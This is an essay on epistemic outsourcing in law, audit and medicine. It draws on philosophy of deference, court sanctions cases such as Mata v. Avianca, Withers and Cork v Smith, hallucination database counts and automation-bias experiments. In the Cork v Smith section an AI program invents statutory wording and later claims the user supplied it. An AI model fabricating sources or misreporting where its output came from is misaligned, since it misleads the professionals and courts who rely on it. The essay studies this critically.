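# Epistemic outsourcing in regulated work and the duty to verify AI outputs

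## What epistemic outsourcing is

Epistemic outsourcing means letting another source do the analysis and judgement behind a conclusion that one then adopts as one's own. The source can be a colleague, a consultancy, a reference work or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot which precedents govern a case and files the answer has outsourced thinking that the client assumes the lawyer did. Having an assistant type a brief is different because it delegates only labour.

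Epistemic outsourcing matters most in regulated work, where a lawyer, doctor, auditor, engineer or compliance officer signs for conclusions that other people must be able to trust. Generative AI (software that composes new text or images on request) is already common in such work. EDRM's *From Training to Execution* (2026), an article from a trade body for electronic discovery, cites a Thomson Reuters finding that about half of professionals in law, tax, accounting and audit, risk and fraud, and government used it in some fashion in 2025. The figure doesn't show how many of them adopted the AI's conclusions as well as using the tool. Concern about people who do so is the reason for the verification duty, a legal, professional or contractual obligation to check an AI output before relying on it.

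The phrase "epistemic outsourcing" has no settled definition. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) mostly writes "cognitive outsourcing", and sometimes "epistemic outsourcing", to mean handing one's information collection and processing to others. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, an interview study, uses "cognitive outsourcing" for clinicians adopting AI suggestions without fully understanding the logic behind them, which makes lack of understanding part of the definition. The educational psychologist Kirschner, in *Offloading?*, complains that even leading scientists confuse outsourcing with offloading, such as writing down intermediate steps to free one's memory. The sociologist Carrigan (2026), in *The pedagogical risks of generative AI*, considers "cognitive outsourcing" a poor concept but one he can't do without.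 He also objects, in *Against 'cognitive outsourcing'*, that the term obscures what choosing to hand something over reveals about how much one cares for the recipient.

Under the definition at the top, epistemic outsourcing requires both that judgement moves from the user to the AI and that the user adopts the result as their own. A consultant who forwards an AI's memo under the AI's name has not outsourced in this sense, because nobody takes the conclusion for the consultant's own.

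### Borrowed reasons

Philosophers worked on this problem long before chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He thinks such beliefs can be rational. In his account, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe some proposition p.

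These reasons are odd because they concern A's competence and inquiry, and add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. Provided it does, Hardwig allows that B may not have done the inquiry, may never be able to do it, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. He argues that B should still defer, because B's own attempt would be worse.

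Experts also depend on other people's knowledge, often within their own field. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was produced. It was never accurate to assume that a professional personally holds all the evidence for what she signs, and a rule based on that assumption would condemn most competent practice.

Hardwig allows exceptions: a layman may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for peers, and may have to suspend belief where experts disagree. But when a lawyer (A in the formula) outsources to a chatbot, the client (B) has good reasons to believe that the lawyer has good reasons, while the lawyer has only the chatbot's paragraph. If that paragraph rests on real cases, the client's belief is still based on evidence, though less directly than the client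 imagines, but if the chatbot made the cases up, the belief has no evidence behind it.

### A calculator, a colleague, a junior and a model

When an auditor adds up a column of invoices on a calculator, she is doing what Kirschner calls offloading. She chose the operation, knows what a sum is, and has not handed any judgement to the calculator.

Now suppose she asks a valuation specialist whether a discount rate looks reasonable. She is handing him some of the judgement, but he can explain his answer, respond to a follow-up question, and admit that the asset is outside his field. He also has a licence and a reputation to lose.

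Next she gives a first-year associate two hundred leases to read and summarise. This time she is delegating a great deal of analysis. She has some protection against mistakes because she knows how juniors go wrong, can ask to see the working papers, and will probably notice if an email sounds nervous or part of the notes lacks detail.

Finally, she uploads the same leases to an AI system and adopts its summary. In some respects, the system does the associate's job faster. But *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI changes its users' thinking, points out that the system also combines search, filtering, synthesis and explanation in one fluent answer, whereas a search engine would have left the user to compare sources. The paper calls this a transfer of epistemic agency, which goes beyond offloading memory.

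The system differs from the associate first in the reasons it gives. A model will produce reasons when asked, and some systems print their reasoning step by step, but the text may not record how the answer came about. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, holds that current systems don't provide reasons in the way humans do. Even when a human expert is vague about a particular judgement, the listener shares a framework with the expert and can reconstruct roughly how it was made. Many AI systems offer no such shared framework. Printed reasoning may even make this problem worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it encourages people to see a mind in the system, then a superior mind, and so to defer to it.

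Accountability also differs, because an associate can lose their career for inventing a source, while a model has no professional registration to lose. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* concludes that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that lacks the capacity for ethical judgement, and *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) makes much the same point about researchers who hand epistemic work to AI.

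For checking, the most important difference between AI systems and human experts is how visible their errors are. Lange says that AI systems lack "failure markers", the hesitation, self-doubt and visible incoherence that warn listeners when a human expert is struggling. This is a little too strong, since a chatbot can hedge, but hedging helps only if it is more common in wrong answers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further. A language model generates text by repeatedly sampling a likely next word, and they argue that nothing inside this process separates a true continuation from a false one. On this view, hallucination, which is fabricated content that an AI system presents as fact, is expected behaviour rather than a malfunction. Their sceptical argument is about mechanism and doesn't establish an error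 rate, since a sampler could be right 60% of the time or 99.9%. Lange accepts that some systems already outperform human experts in narrow domains. Whoever is right, the reviewer (whoever checks the output, whether or not the same person signs for it) still has to tell true sentences from false ones written in the same confident prose.

Some errors show even less than others. An error of commission is a mistake present in the output, such as an invented citation. An error of omission is something that should be there and is missing, such as a controlling precedent. The first can at least be looked up. The second leaves nothing on the page to look up, and a reviewer who verifies every line of a memo can pass it with the decisive case absent. (Psychologists who study pilots use the same two words for the operator's failures: obeying a bad prompt, and missing a fault that the automation did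 not flag.)

Omissions also undermine the division of labour in EDRM's *From Competence to Judgment* (2026), which assigns organisation and synthesis to AI and leaves the lawyer to determine what matters and what is reliable. Synthesising ten thousand documents already involves deciding what matters, so a lawyer who reads only the synthesis is judging only the material the AI included.

### Ted and the signature

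Ahlstrom-Vij argues that epistemic outsourcing isn't wrong in itself. His argument is worth considering carefully because much of the unease about AI rests on the intuition that it is.

Ahlstrom-Vij imagines Ted, who learns about the world from online sources, knows nothing about their credentials and believes whatever they tell him. He defines an epistemic problem as a problem with getting true beliefs and avoiding false ones. A problem with something *as such* is one that can't be solved while that thing stays in place. If a computer won't boot because its hard drive has crashed, it has a problem with the hard drive as such. A cook who burns food in a frying pan has no problem with heat as such, since using more oil or stirring more would also solve the problem.

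He says Ted's outsourcing is a frying pan case. If Ted's sources are unreliable, one can train him to screen them or make the sources themselves reliable. The second remedy leaves his blind trust unchanged, and it may be easier. Schools vet teachers and textbooks so that pupils can simply believe them, while people who try to detect lies barely beat chance. If Ted is merely lucky in his sources, the remedy is to ensure that any source he might easily have used instead is also reliable, as a school does when it arranges a competent substitute teacher. Ted's trust may not be irrational even if he has no positive reasons for it, because investigating well would only take time to confirm that his reliable sources are reliable, and investigating badly might lead him to drop them for worse ones. Everyone depends on others, and this is mostly healthy, since a person who took nobody's word for anything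 would know almost nothing.

This argument is hard to fault if truth is all that counts, though Ahlstrom-Vij does not claim to have proved it conclusively. It also raises a choice that anyone who writes a verification rule makes, knowingly or not, between improving the source and improving the person who checks it.

A signing professional is not in Ted's position, however, because of how regulated work operates. A licence lets the public skip an assessment it couldn't make anyway. In Hardwig's terms, it gives B good reasons to believe in A, but it covers only A's competence, not the software A consults. The people who then rely on A often never chose her. Lenders read the audit opinion, a judge relies on counsel's citations, and tenants sleep in a building whose engineer they will never meet. The law also reserves some decisions, such as prescribing certain drugs or conducting litigation,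 to people with the right authorisation. If the tool in effect decides and the licensed person only signs, the reservation no longer serves its purpose. Clients are also paying for the professional's discretion. *Becoming, Doing, Being* (Bell and Rogers, 2025) describes professional work as the application of distinctive knowledge to specific situations, with a high level of discretion and under both epistemic and ethical standards.

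Several parts of the argument from Ted's case fail when applied to an auditor who signs off on a system's output. The argument that checking wastes effort assumes reliable sources. A philosopher can stipulate that, but an auditor must decide whether to check before she knows, and a rule-maker must choose a policy that also covers people whose sources are bad. Third parties also read the auditor's signature as a second opinion. If she adopted the system's view without examining it, they count one opinion twice and are too confident even when the conclusion is true. That is an epistemic problem by Ahlstrom-Vij's own standard, though for the reader rather than for Ted. Finally, the client paid for an examination as well as a true conclusion. A signature that implies an examination nobody made is false even if the conclusion is correct.

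Professionals may still outsource, as doctors properly do when they rely on laboratories and auditors when they rely on valuers. But their professional position adds a condition, and Hila (2024) states a usable version of it in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. According to Hila, rational agents understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of its source, and they have a duty to do so within their domain of competence. Hila also maintains that only understanding the basis produces knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij would presumably object, but a rule-maker doesn't need to settle that dispute.

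### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Say the source does have a good record. What should the professional do with its verdict when she has a view of her own?

Preemption, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, holds that the authority's view should replace one's own reasons. The total evidence view instead treats the authority's view as one weighty consideration among others. The case for preemption rests on track records. In an invented example, an auditor and an AI system each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 leases. The system is right 95% of the time, the auditor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 230 leases, of which the system is right on 190 and the auditor on 40. If she always defers, 95% of the final answers are correct. If she always follows her own view, 80% are correct. Settling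 the disagreements by tossing a coin gives 87.5%, so deferring only some of the time is less accurate than always deferring.

Overriding the system makes her less accurate unless she can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes. In the example, the system is wrong in only 17% of disagreements, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override is worthwhile only when something about the particular case raises the chance that the system is wrong above one half. Lange's version of the total evidence view in effect lists when this might happen. The user should withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise the user defers.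 Lange's rule is therefore closer to preemption than it sounds, since the two give the same result when none of the four conditions applies. He also thinks that few current systems have earned this default deference, though some narrowly focused and clinically validated medical imaging tools come close.

A person who signs has different duties under the two views. Under preemption, she vouches for her choice of source, so she should study its validation record, and rereading the file would waste her time. Some writers on medicine lean towards this view. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* reports the bioethicist London's argument that reliable performance validated across different conditions can matter more than a transparent process. The same article maintains that reliable output is not enough for epistemic authority,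 which in medicine also requires theoretical understanding and a practice of justification. Under the total evidence view, she needs her own reasons to weigh, so she must know the file. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* recommends something similar for psychological diagnosis, where the clinician would treat AI outputs as provisional hypotheses and test them.

The total evidence view seems to fit most signed work better, mainly because of Lange's fourth condition. Professionals routinely know things the system was never given, such as what the client said on the phone or how the patient walked into the room. Hardwig's case for pure deference was also meant for laymen who cannot assess the expert's reasons, whereas a licence certifies that a professional can assess them.

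But the view assumes that people do the weighing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how it can lead clinicians to reverse a correct decision. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, observe that diagnostic AI increasingly delivers its conclusion before the clinician has formed one, so the clinician's "independent" reasons may be biased towards the machine's conclusion from the start. Lawyers have begun to worry about an extreme form of this, which they call "cognitive surrender", a term also used in recent experiments. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports the concern from interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial firms.

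The aim of a check is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suspicion alone won't achieve this. If the auditor always chose her own answer over the system's, she would catch 40 of its 50 errors but also reject 190 correct answers.

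## Recognising unchecked reliance: cases from regulated work

Appropriate reliance and blind trust look alike from outside, because the signature on the page is the same. If outsiders eventually notice anything, it is an escaped error, meaning a wrong output that passes the check and that somebody then relies on. Courts are a good place to look for these errors because a filing usually has an opponent who wants to find fault with it and a judge who may look up what it cites, and judges publish their reasons. The cases here therefore all emerged in court or in reporting about courts, although the people who relied on AI include a police officer, an expert witness and a judge as well as practising lawyers.

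### A firm that already had the rule

Most accounts begin with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two lawyers in a Manhattan lawsuit against an airline filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". According to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), the defence was that the lawyer hadn't understood how the tool worked and had trusted it to be correct, which was at least a believable excuse in 2023. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that he found bad faith partly because of false and misleading statements to the court.

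In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. In late 2025 both sides filed memoranda citing cases that don't exist, four on the city's side and two on the plaintiff's. Judge Sharion Aycock noticed when she couldn't find them. Her *Sanctions Order* of June 2026, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, is useful to rule-makers because one of the firms already had the rule that most people would propose.

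The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm that had been using AI research software for only ninety days when the judge challenged the citations. The firm's policy, adopted in 2025, required its attorneys to verify the software's output independently, and most of the training courses she attended that year included some material on AI. She also told the judge that the designer had built the software for the places where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, though she backed away from this claim when the judge expressed concern. Despite the policy, the training and the tool's known limitation, she did not look up four cases.

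As a further safeguard, out-of-state lawyers may appear in that court only alongside a local lawyer, who stays responsible for the conduct of the case. The city's local lawyer had let his colleague put his signature on earlier filings that he hadn't read, and he didn't see these ones before she filed them. The plaintiff's local lawyer discussed the substance of drafts with her colleague but didn't review the citations. Neither local lawyer knew that their colleague was using AI.

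The city's lead lawyer pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases she cited weren't real. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who had called the same coincidence "a stroke of pure luck". Under the federal rules, anyone who signs a brief certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, and this lawyer hadn't.

The four lawyers paid a total of $8,000 in fines. Aycock barred two of them, who had drafted the filings, from her court for two years, disqualified the two local lawyers from the case, and referred all four for discipline. The clients probably lost more, because she had cancelled their trial, due in March 2026, and given both sides sixty days to find new lawyers. The plaintiff's case could be dismissed if he neither found a new lawyer nor told the court that he would represent himself.

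In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama prison case from which Aycock took her phrase, a lawyer also filed fake citations despite his firm's internal controls, and EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* concludes that rules alone offer no protection when individual lawyers ignore them. These cases show that a written policy can fail, but they don't show that policies make no difference, because courts don't write opinions about filings in which a policy prevented the error. Punishment can fail too, though again this doesn't show that it makes no difference. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers*, a sole practitioner with no AI policy, apologised to Aycock in January 2026 and then, in March, filed two more documents containing invented cases and statutes, this time in a bankruptcy court.

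### The rule that nobody opened

Published cases rarely show how an unchecked AI output ends up in a signed document. Mullen's (2026) judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* is an exception, because the law firm Pinsent Masons gave him about 59 pages of its associate's chats with an AI program.

The application was an almost clerical request to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement because he was moving to a new firm. The draft order also asked for his "release", which frees an office-holder from liability. Mullen could see a power to grant this for company administrations but not for liquidations, so on 20 March 2026 the court office emailed the solicitors to ask where the power came from.

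A junior associate put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. Its first suggestions included rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which it described as a rule about block transfers, though the rule concerns the inspection of court files. The associate then asked about rule 12.37 instead. Paragraph (5) of that rule is about who may apply, but the program produced a version that expressly allowed release. When the associate asked for the exact wording, the program generated a full text with limbs (a) and (b), in convincing statutory style.

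The program's answer included the invented text and a warning that the exact wording was uncertain and that the associate should verify it on the government's legislation website before relying on it. The associate then emailed the text to a senior associate without the warning or any mention of AI.

The senior associate had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found nothing. She assumed that her junior had found what she had missed. The supervising partner received the draft letter, took the quotation at face value and replied that it looked "good to go". The associate then gave the letter what she later called a cursory review, because the partner had already been through it. Three qualified solicitors had now handled a quotation from a public rule, and none of them had opened the rule. In Hardwig's terms, each supervisor had good reasons to believe that someone else had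 good reasons, but the paragraph they relied on had no evidence behind it.

That same afternoon the associate asked the program for the wording twice more and got the same text with more warnings. When asked where the quotation came from, the program answered that the associate had supplied it. The associate had asked for the passage in the letter, but the program had generated the fictitious text ten days earlier. The program's last message recommended checking the source, which would take a few minutes. Nine minutes later the associate sent the letter to the court, after removing the quotation marks but keeping the italics and the words "provides as follows".

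There was no opponent to object. Mullen found the error because he was surprised to learn of a clear rule he had never noticed in a chapter he occasionally consulted. He looked it up, then searched the rules for its phrases.

The firm's response when the court asked for an explanation was arguably worse. The associate pasted the true text of rule 12.37 into the program, which correctly replied that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rule and that the honest course was to admit this and withdraw the claim. The associate asked it to remove the apology and give a reason why the firm had cited paragraph (5). Meanwhile the senior associate, who believed that some research lay behind the letter, told the junior to explain that the text was a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". The junior pasted that message into the chat, and the program filled in the placeholders. The court received the result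 on 15 April as the firm's account of its own reasoning, which Mullen found impossible to accept.

Pinsent Masons also had a policy, which made users responsible for fact-checking and sense-checking all outputs and required an appropriately qualified person to check client work produced with AI. The firm paid its former clients' extra costs, including those of instructing new solicitors, and reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, whose warning notice to the profession cites the case, according to The Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. Mullen publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors. He added that a plain account of the first mistake, with an apology, might have ended the matter with only a costs order.

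The system gave repeated warnings in plain English, so Lange's complaint that AI systems lack failure markers doesn't fit this case well. But the warnings stayed in the chat window when the text was passed on, so the two people responsible for checking the associate's work saw only the confident part. A rule that relies on a system's own warnings must specify how they reach the reviewer.

### A prosecutor, a police officer, an expert and a judge

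People can also adopt an AI's conclusion without deciding to consult an AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an acting senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London. The reference apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two senior judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, a Ukrainian summary of a wider Guardian investigation, adds that the prosecution service had already apologised that summer for two invented cases in extradition appeals. Someone who thinks she is using a search engine may not realise that a policy on "using AI tools" applies to her.

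The same investigation found a case in which checking each fact would not have been enough. A man had threatened his former wife and her children with a knife. The investigating officer gave Microsoft Copilot a transcript of conversations with the mother and asked it to write her personal statement, tough and emotional enough to move the judge. Such a statement matters to a sentencing judge because it describes, in the victim's own words, how the crime affected her. Here Copilot generated the wording, so even if every event in the statement was true, somebody would have had to ask the woman whether the words were hers.

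Two further cases come from a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations kept by Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher. In November 2025 a regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, cut an expert's fee to zero because the expert's submission contained fabricated material, apparently from AI. In the same month Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law. The expert's case is the closest to an auditor's or an engineer's position, because a court consults an expert for analysis it can't do itself and so has little to rely on besides the expert's diligence.

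The number of judges who use AI is probably not negligible. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a survey of US federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research. Fewer people are also in a position to stop a judge's mistake, because nobody above the judge reads the order unless a party appeals.

Audit files, credit decisions and patient records are even less likely to be read by someone looking for errors. No opposing party challenges a bank's compliance memo, and most people who depend on an audit opinion never see the working papers. A profession may therefore have few public cases of unchecked reliance because its reviewers are careful, or only because its files are private.

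### What 2,334 cases amount to

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the figure at about 712.

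Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgement call. He doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

Many of the cases in the headline figure don't involve professionals. Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved a party representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 carried a professional sanction, since a warning or an order to explain oneself is enough for inclusion. The British figures are similar. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of his 100 entries to people without a lawyer and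 18 to lawyers or their firms, and cautions that inclusion doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

In another respect, the count is far too small. It can't include errors that nobody noticed, that lawyers quietly fixed, or that occurred in cases settled before any ruling. Coverage is best in the United States because court records are easier to access there.

The number of decisions in the database is not a rate either. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and he may be right. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text flagged by an AI detector rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but if those figures are roughly right, AI-assisted filings vastly outnumber the decisions in the database. This could be because most people check their work or because most errors go unnoticed,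 and a rule-maker can't tell which from the count.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports the same decline, and Charlotin credits it largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as more cases are found. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 when 2025 ended. If Charlotin dates cases by decision, he must have found some 230 of the older ones later, and the recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. The filings in *Withers* were about seven months old when Aycock imposed sanctions, so a quarter's count partly reflects how people used the previous year's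 software.

### Invented facts and unexamined analysis

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives figures from LawDistrict, a vendor that classified 3,609 errors in these records. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also finds that fabricated citations are the most common error.

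Those categories cover 99% of the errors, and all of them are errors of commission, which a sceptical reader can look up. Almost none of the recorded errors are missing precedents. Omissions probably don't get caught, or don't get recorded as AI errors when they do, since AI systems that invent so many authorities are unlikely to overlook so few.

Williams explains that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This requires re-performance, which means doing the task again without seeing the AI output and then comparing the results. Hardly anyone does this for a document that looks finished. An opponent in litigation partly does, because she researches the same question for the other side, which is another reason why cases come from courts rather than compliance departments. Even so, an omission she finds will look like ordinary bad lawyering. A brief that ignores the leading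 authority simply loses, without anyone asking about AI as they immediately would if it cited a case that doesn't exist. Williams mentions a New York judge who regards "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring the controlling appeal court, as a major problem in AI-generated filings, but no database has a column for it.

The distortion can be large. Suppose AI leads to 50 filings with a fake citation and 200 with a missed precedent. If courts expose 80% of the fakes and attribute 5% of the omissions to AI, the public record will contain 40 fakes and 10 omissions. A reader would conclude that fake citations were four-fifths of the problem, when they were one-fifth. The real numbers are unknown, and unexamined analysis could be rarer than this, or mostly correct. But known cases would over-represent fake citations under almost any realistic assumptions, because fake citations are easier to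 expose.

In *Cork v Smith*, the court saw one invented rule, but the chat logs contained many more errors. One of them placed section 173 of the Insolvency Act under compulsory liquidation, when it governs voluntary liquidation. These errors would never have surfaced without the logs, which the firm produced only because the invented rule had made a judge suspicious. Mullen also observed that the 14 April letter was not primarily the result of a hallucination. Many of the provisions it cited were real, and the senior associate had checked them. But nobody had examined whether they supported the conclusion, or whether anyone had ever reasoned that way.

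A lawyer can combine careful sourcing with outsourced analysis more innocently. In a Kentucky case in Charlotin's database, counsel said he had researched the relevant cases first, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The filing still contained three fabricated authorities and two misrepresented ones. If ChatGPT had used only the real cases and interpreted them too favourably, the court would probably have had no reason to question him.

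Citation checkers will therefore do less good than their results suggest, because they remove the errors that were easiest to see but leave the reasoning that the fake citations supported. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that had relied on them. According to Vaquill, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. The total bill was $110,204.38, the largest among the American entries involving lawyers. If better models are now reducing fabrication, as Charlotin thinks, the number of cases could keep falling while people check no more of the analysis than before.

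### Outward signs

Supervisors need to spot unchecked reliance before a judge looks up the rule. The cases suggest some earlier signs, although each has an innocent explanation that a supervisor should rule out.

One sign of unchecked reliance is text that passes through a reviewer unchanged. The invented paragraph (5) was copied word for word from chat to email to letter. Copying went in the other direction too. The junior associate pasted the senior associate's questions straight into the program, so the senior associate received the program's answers as if they were her junior's. A single unedited output proves little, because a correct output needs no edits, but a long run of them is stronger evidence. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of outputs and a reviewer has approved 100 in a row without changing anything. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 were right is 0.95 to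 the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so she has almost certainly approved at least one error. This inference requires a rough estimate of the tool's error rate on that kind of work, which many firms won't have.

Review time is also revealing, mostly when it is too short. The local lawyer in *Withers* never saw the city's filings, and a log would have shown no time spent on them. The senior associate at Pinsent Masons wrote at 2pm that she was checking the letter and at 2.10pm that it was fine. Those ten minutes were ample for opening one rule on a public website. A time record can prove that someone didn't do the work if the time is shorter than the work could possibly take, but a longer time doesn't prove that they did it. A supervisor who sets a minimum may just get reviewers who leave the document open for longer.

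Another sign of unchecked reliance is a reviewer who can't explain the conclusion. The senior associate was, in her own words, "confused as to why we had referred to this provision", but she still approved the 14 April letter. Her confusion was the best evidence available to her that something had gone wrong, and she treated it as a gap in her own knowledge. The prosecutor's explanation to the High Court also failed. Asking people to explain what they sign is a good test, but a written explanation may come from the same source as the original error, as the associate's did. An explanation given in conversation, without the program open, is harder to outsource. Some experts struggle to put sound judgements into words, as the last section noted, so it helps to ask specifically which document the conclusion came from and what the reviewer saw when they opened it.

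The clearest sign is a correction that contains new errors. When told that the quotation didn't exist, the associate asked the program again, and it attributed the invented text to paragraph (8) of the same rule, which didn't contain it either. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that a corrected brief from lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, contained more fake cases. In an Indiana suit in Charlotin's database, a man representing himself asked for permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", and the index he then filed contained further hallucinations. People are, or should be, most careful just after a judge has caught them. If their correction is also wrong, they most likely produced it the same way as the original, and a supervisor should assume that they produced the rest of their recent work that way too.

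The table sets out the seven main cases.

| Case | Judgement handed over | Check that should have happened | How the error came to light | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (US, 2023) | Finding precedents | Lawyers read the cases they cite | The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases | The lawyers and their firm: $5,000 |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (US, 2026) | Legal research and drafting | Independent verification, required by one firm's written policy; review by local lawyers | The judge couldn't find the cases | Four lawyers: $8,000 in fines, removal from the case; clients: their lawyers and trial date |
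| Pinsent Masons letters, *Cork v Smith* (England, 2026) | Finding a legal power, then explaining the mistake | Fact-checking under the firm's policy; review by two supervisors | The judge looked up the rule | The firm, which paid its former clients' extra costs; the court, in time |
| Crown prosecutor (England, 2026) | Finding a precedent, through a web search | Prosecutor reads the case | High Court proceedings | The prosecutor, in public criticism |
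| Police officer (England and Wales, reported 2026) | Wording a victim's statement | Victim confirms that the words are hers | A newspaper investigation | No cost reported |
| Expert witness (Germany, 2025) | Part of an expert submission | Expert's own examination | The court's ruling | The expert, who lost the whole fee |
| Judge (Colombia, 2025) | Quoting case law in an order | Judge reads the decisions quoted | The Supreme Court's ruling | The parties, whose order the court quashed |

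## How often professionals catch AI errors

Researchers can estimate a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects, by giving people AI advice that the researchers know is wrong and counting how many reject it. Court records can't be used for this because the errors that reviewers catch are never filed. Results vary widely between experiments. In one, inexperienced radiologists were right about one time in five after bad advice, while clinicians in another rejected about three in four wrong machine readings of heart traces. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where a case usually has a known answer against which to check people's judgments.

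### Bad advice about mammograms

In the best-known experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*). They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

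Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced readers to choose the right category, but they still misclassified over half of the images.

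The team never tested the radiologists without AI, so the experiment can't show that the AI caused accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the team acknowledged this limitation. The 80% is the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was correct. Nobody knows how they would have done on the 12 other images unaided, and those images may have been harder.

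In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, first alone and then with advice from an invented AI that was right on 18 images and wrong on three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the advice. Participants did worse on the three images the AI got wrong than on the other 18, but they had also done worse on those three before seeing any advice, so part of the gap came from the images themselves.

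Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but that the experiment doesn't estimate how large the effect is in routine screening. These limitations may bias the measured catch rate in opposite directions. Readers may take less care when nothing is at stake, which would make the rate too low. But readers who see a wrong suggestion every few images have more reason for suspicion than they would in a clinic, which would make it too high.

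The effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The supervisors in *Cork v Smith* faced a similar problem, since they thought they were reading a junior colleague's research.

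### Cancers that the AI didn't flag

The wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment were errors of commission because they gave readers a false category. Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking experiment on errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

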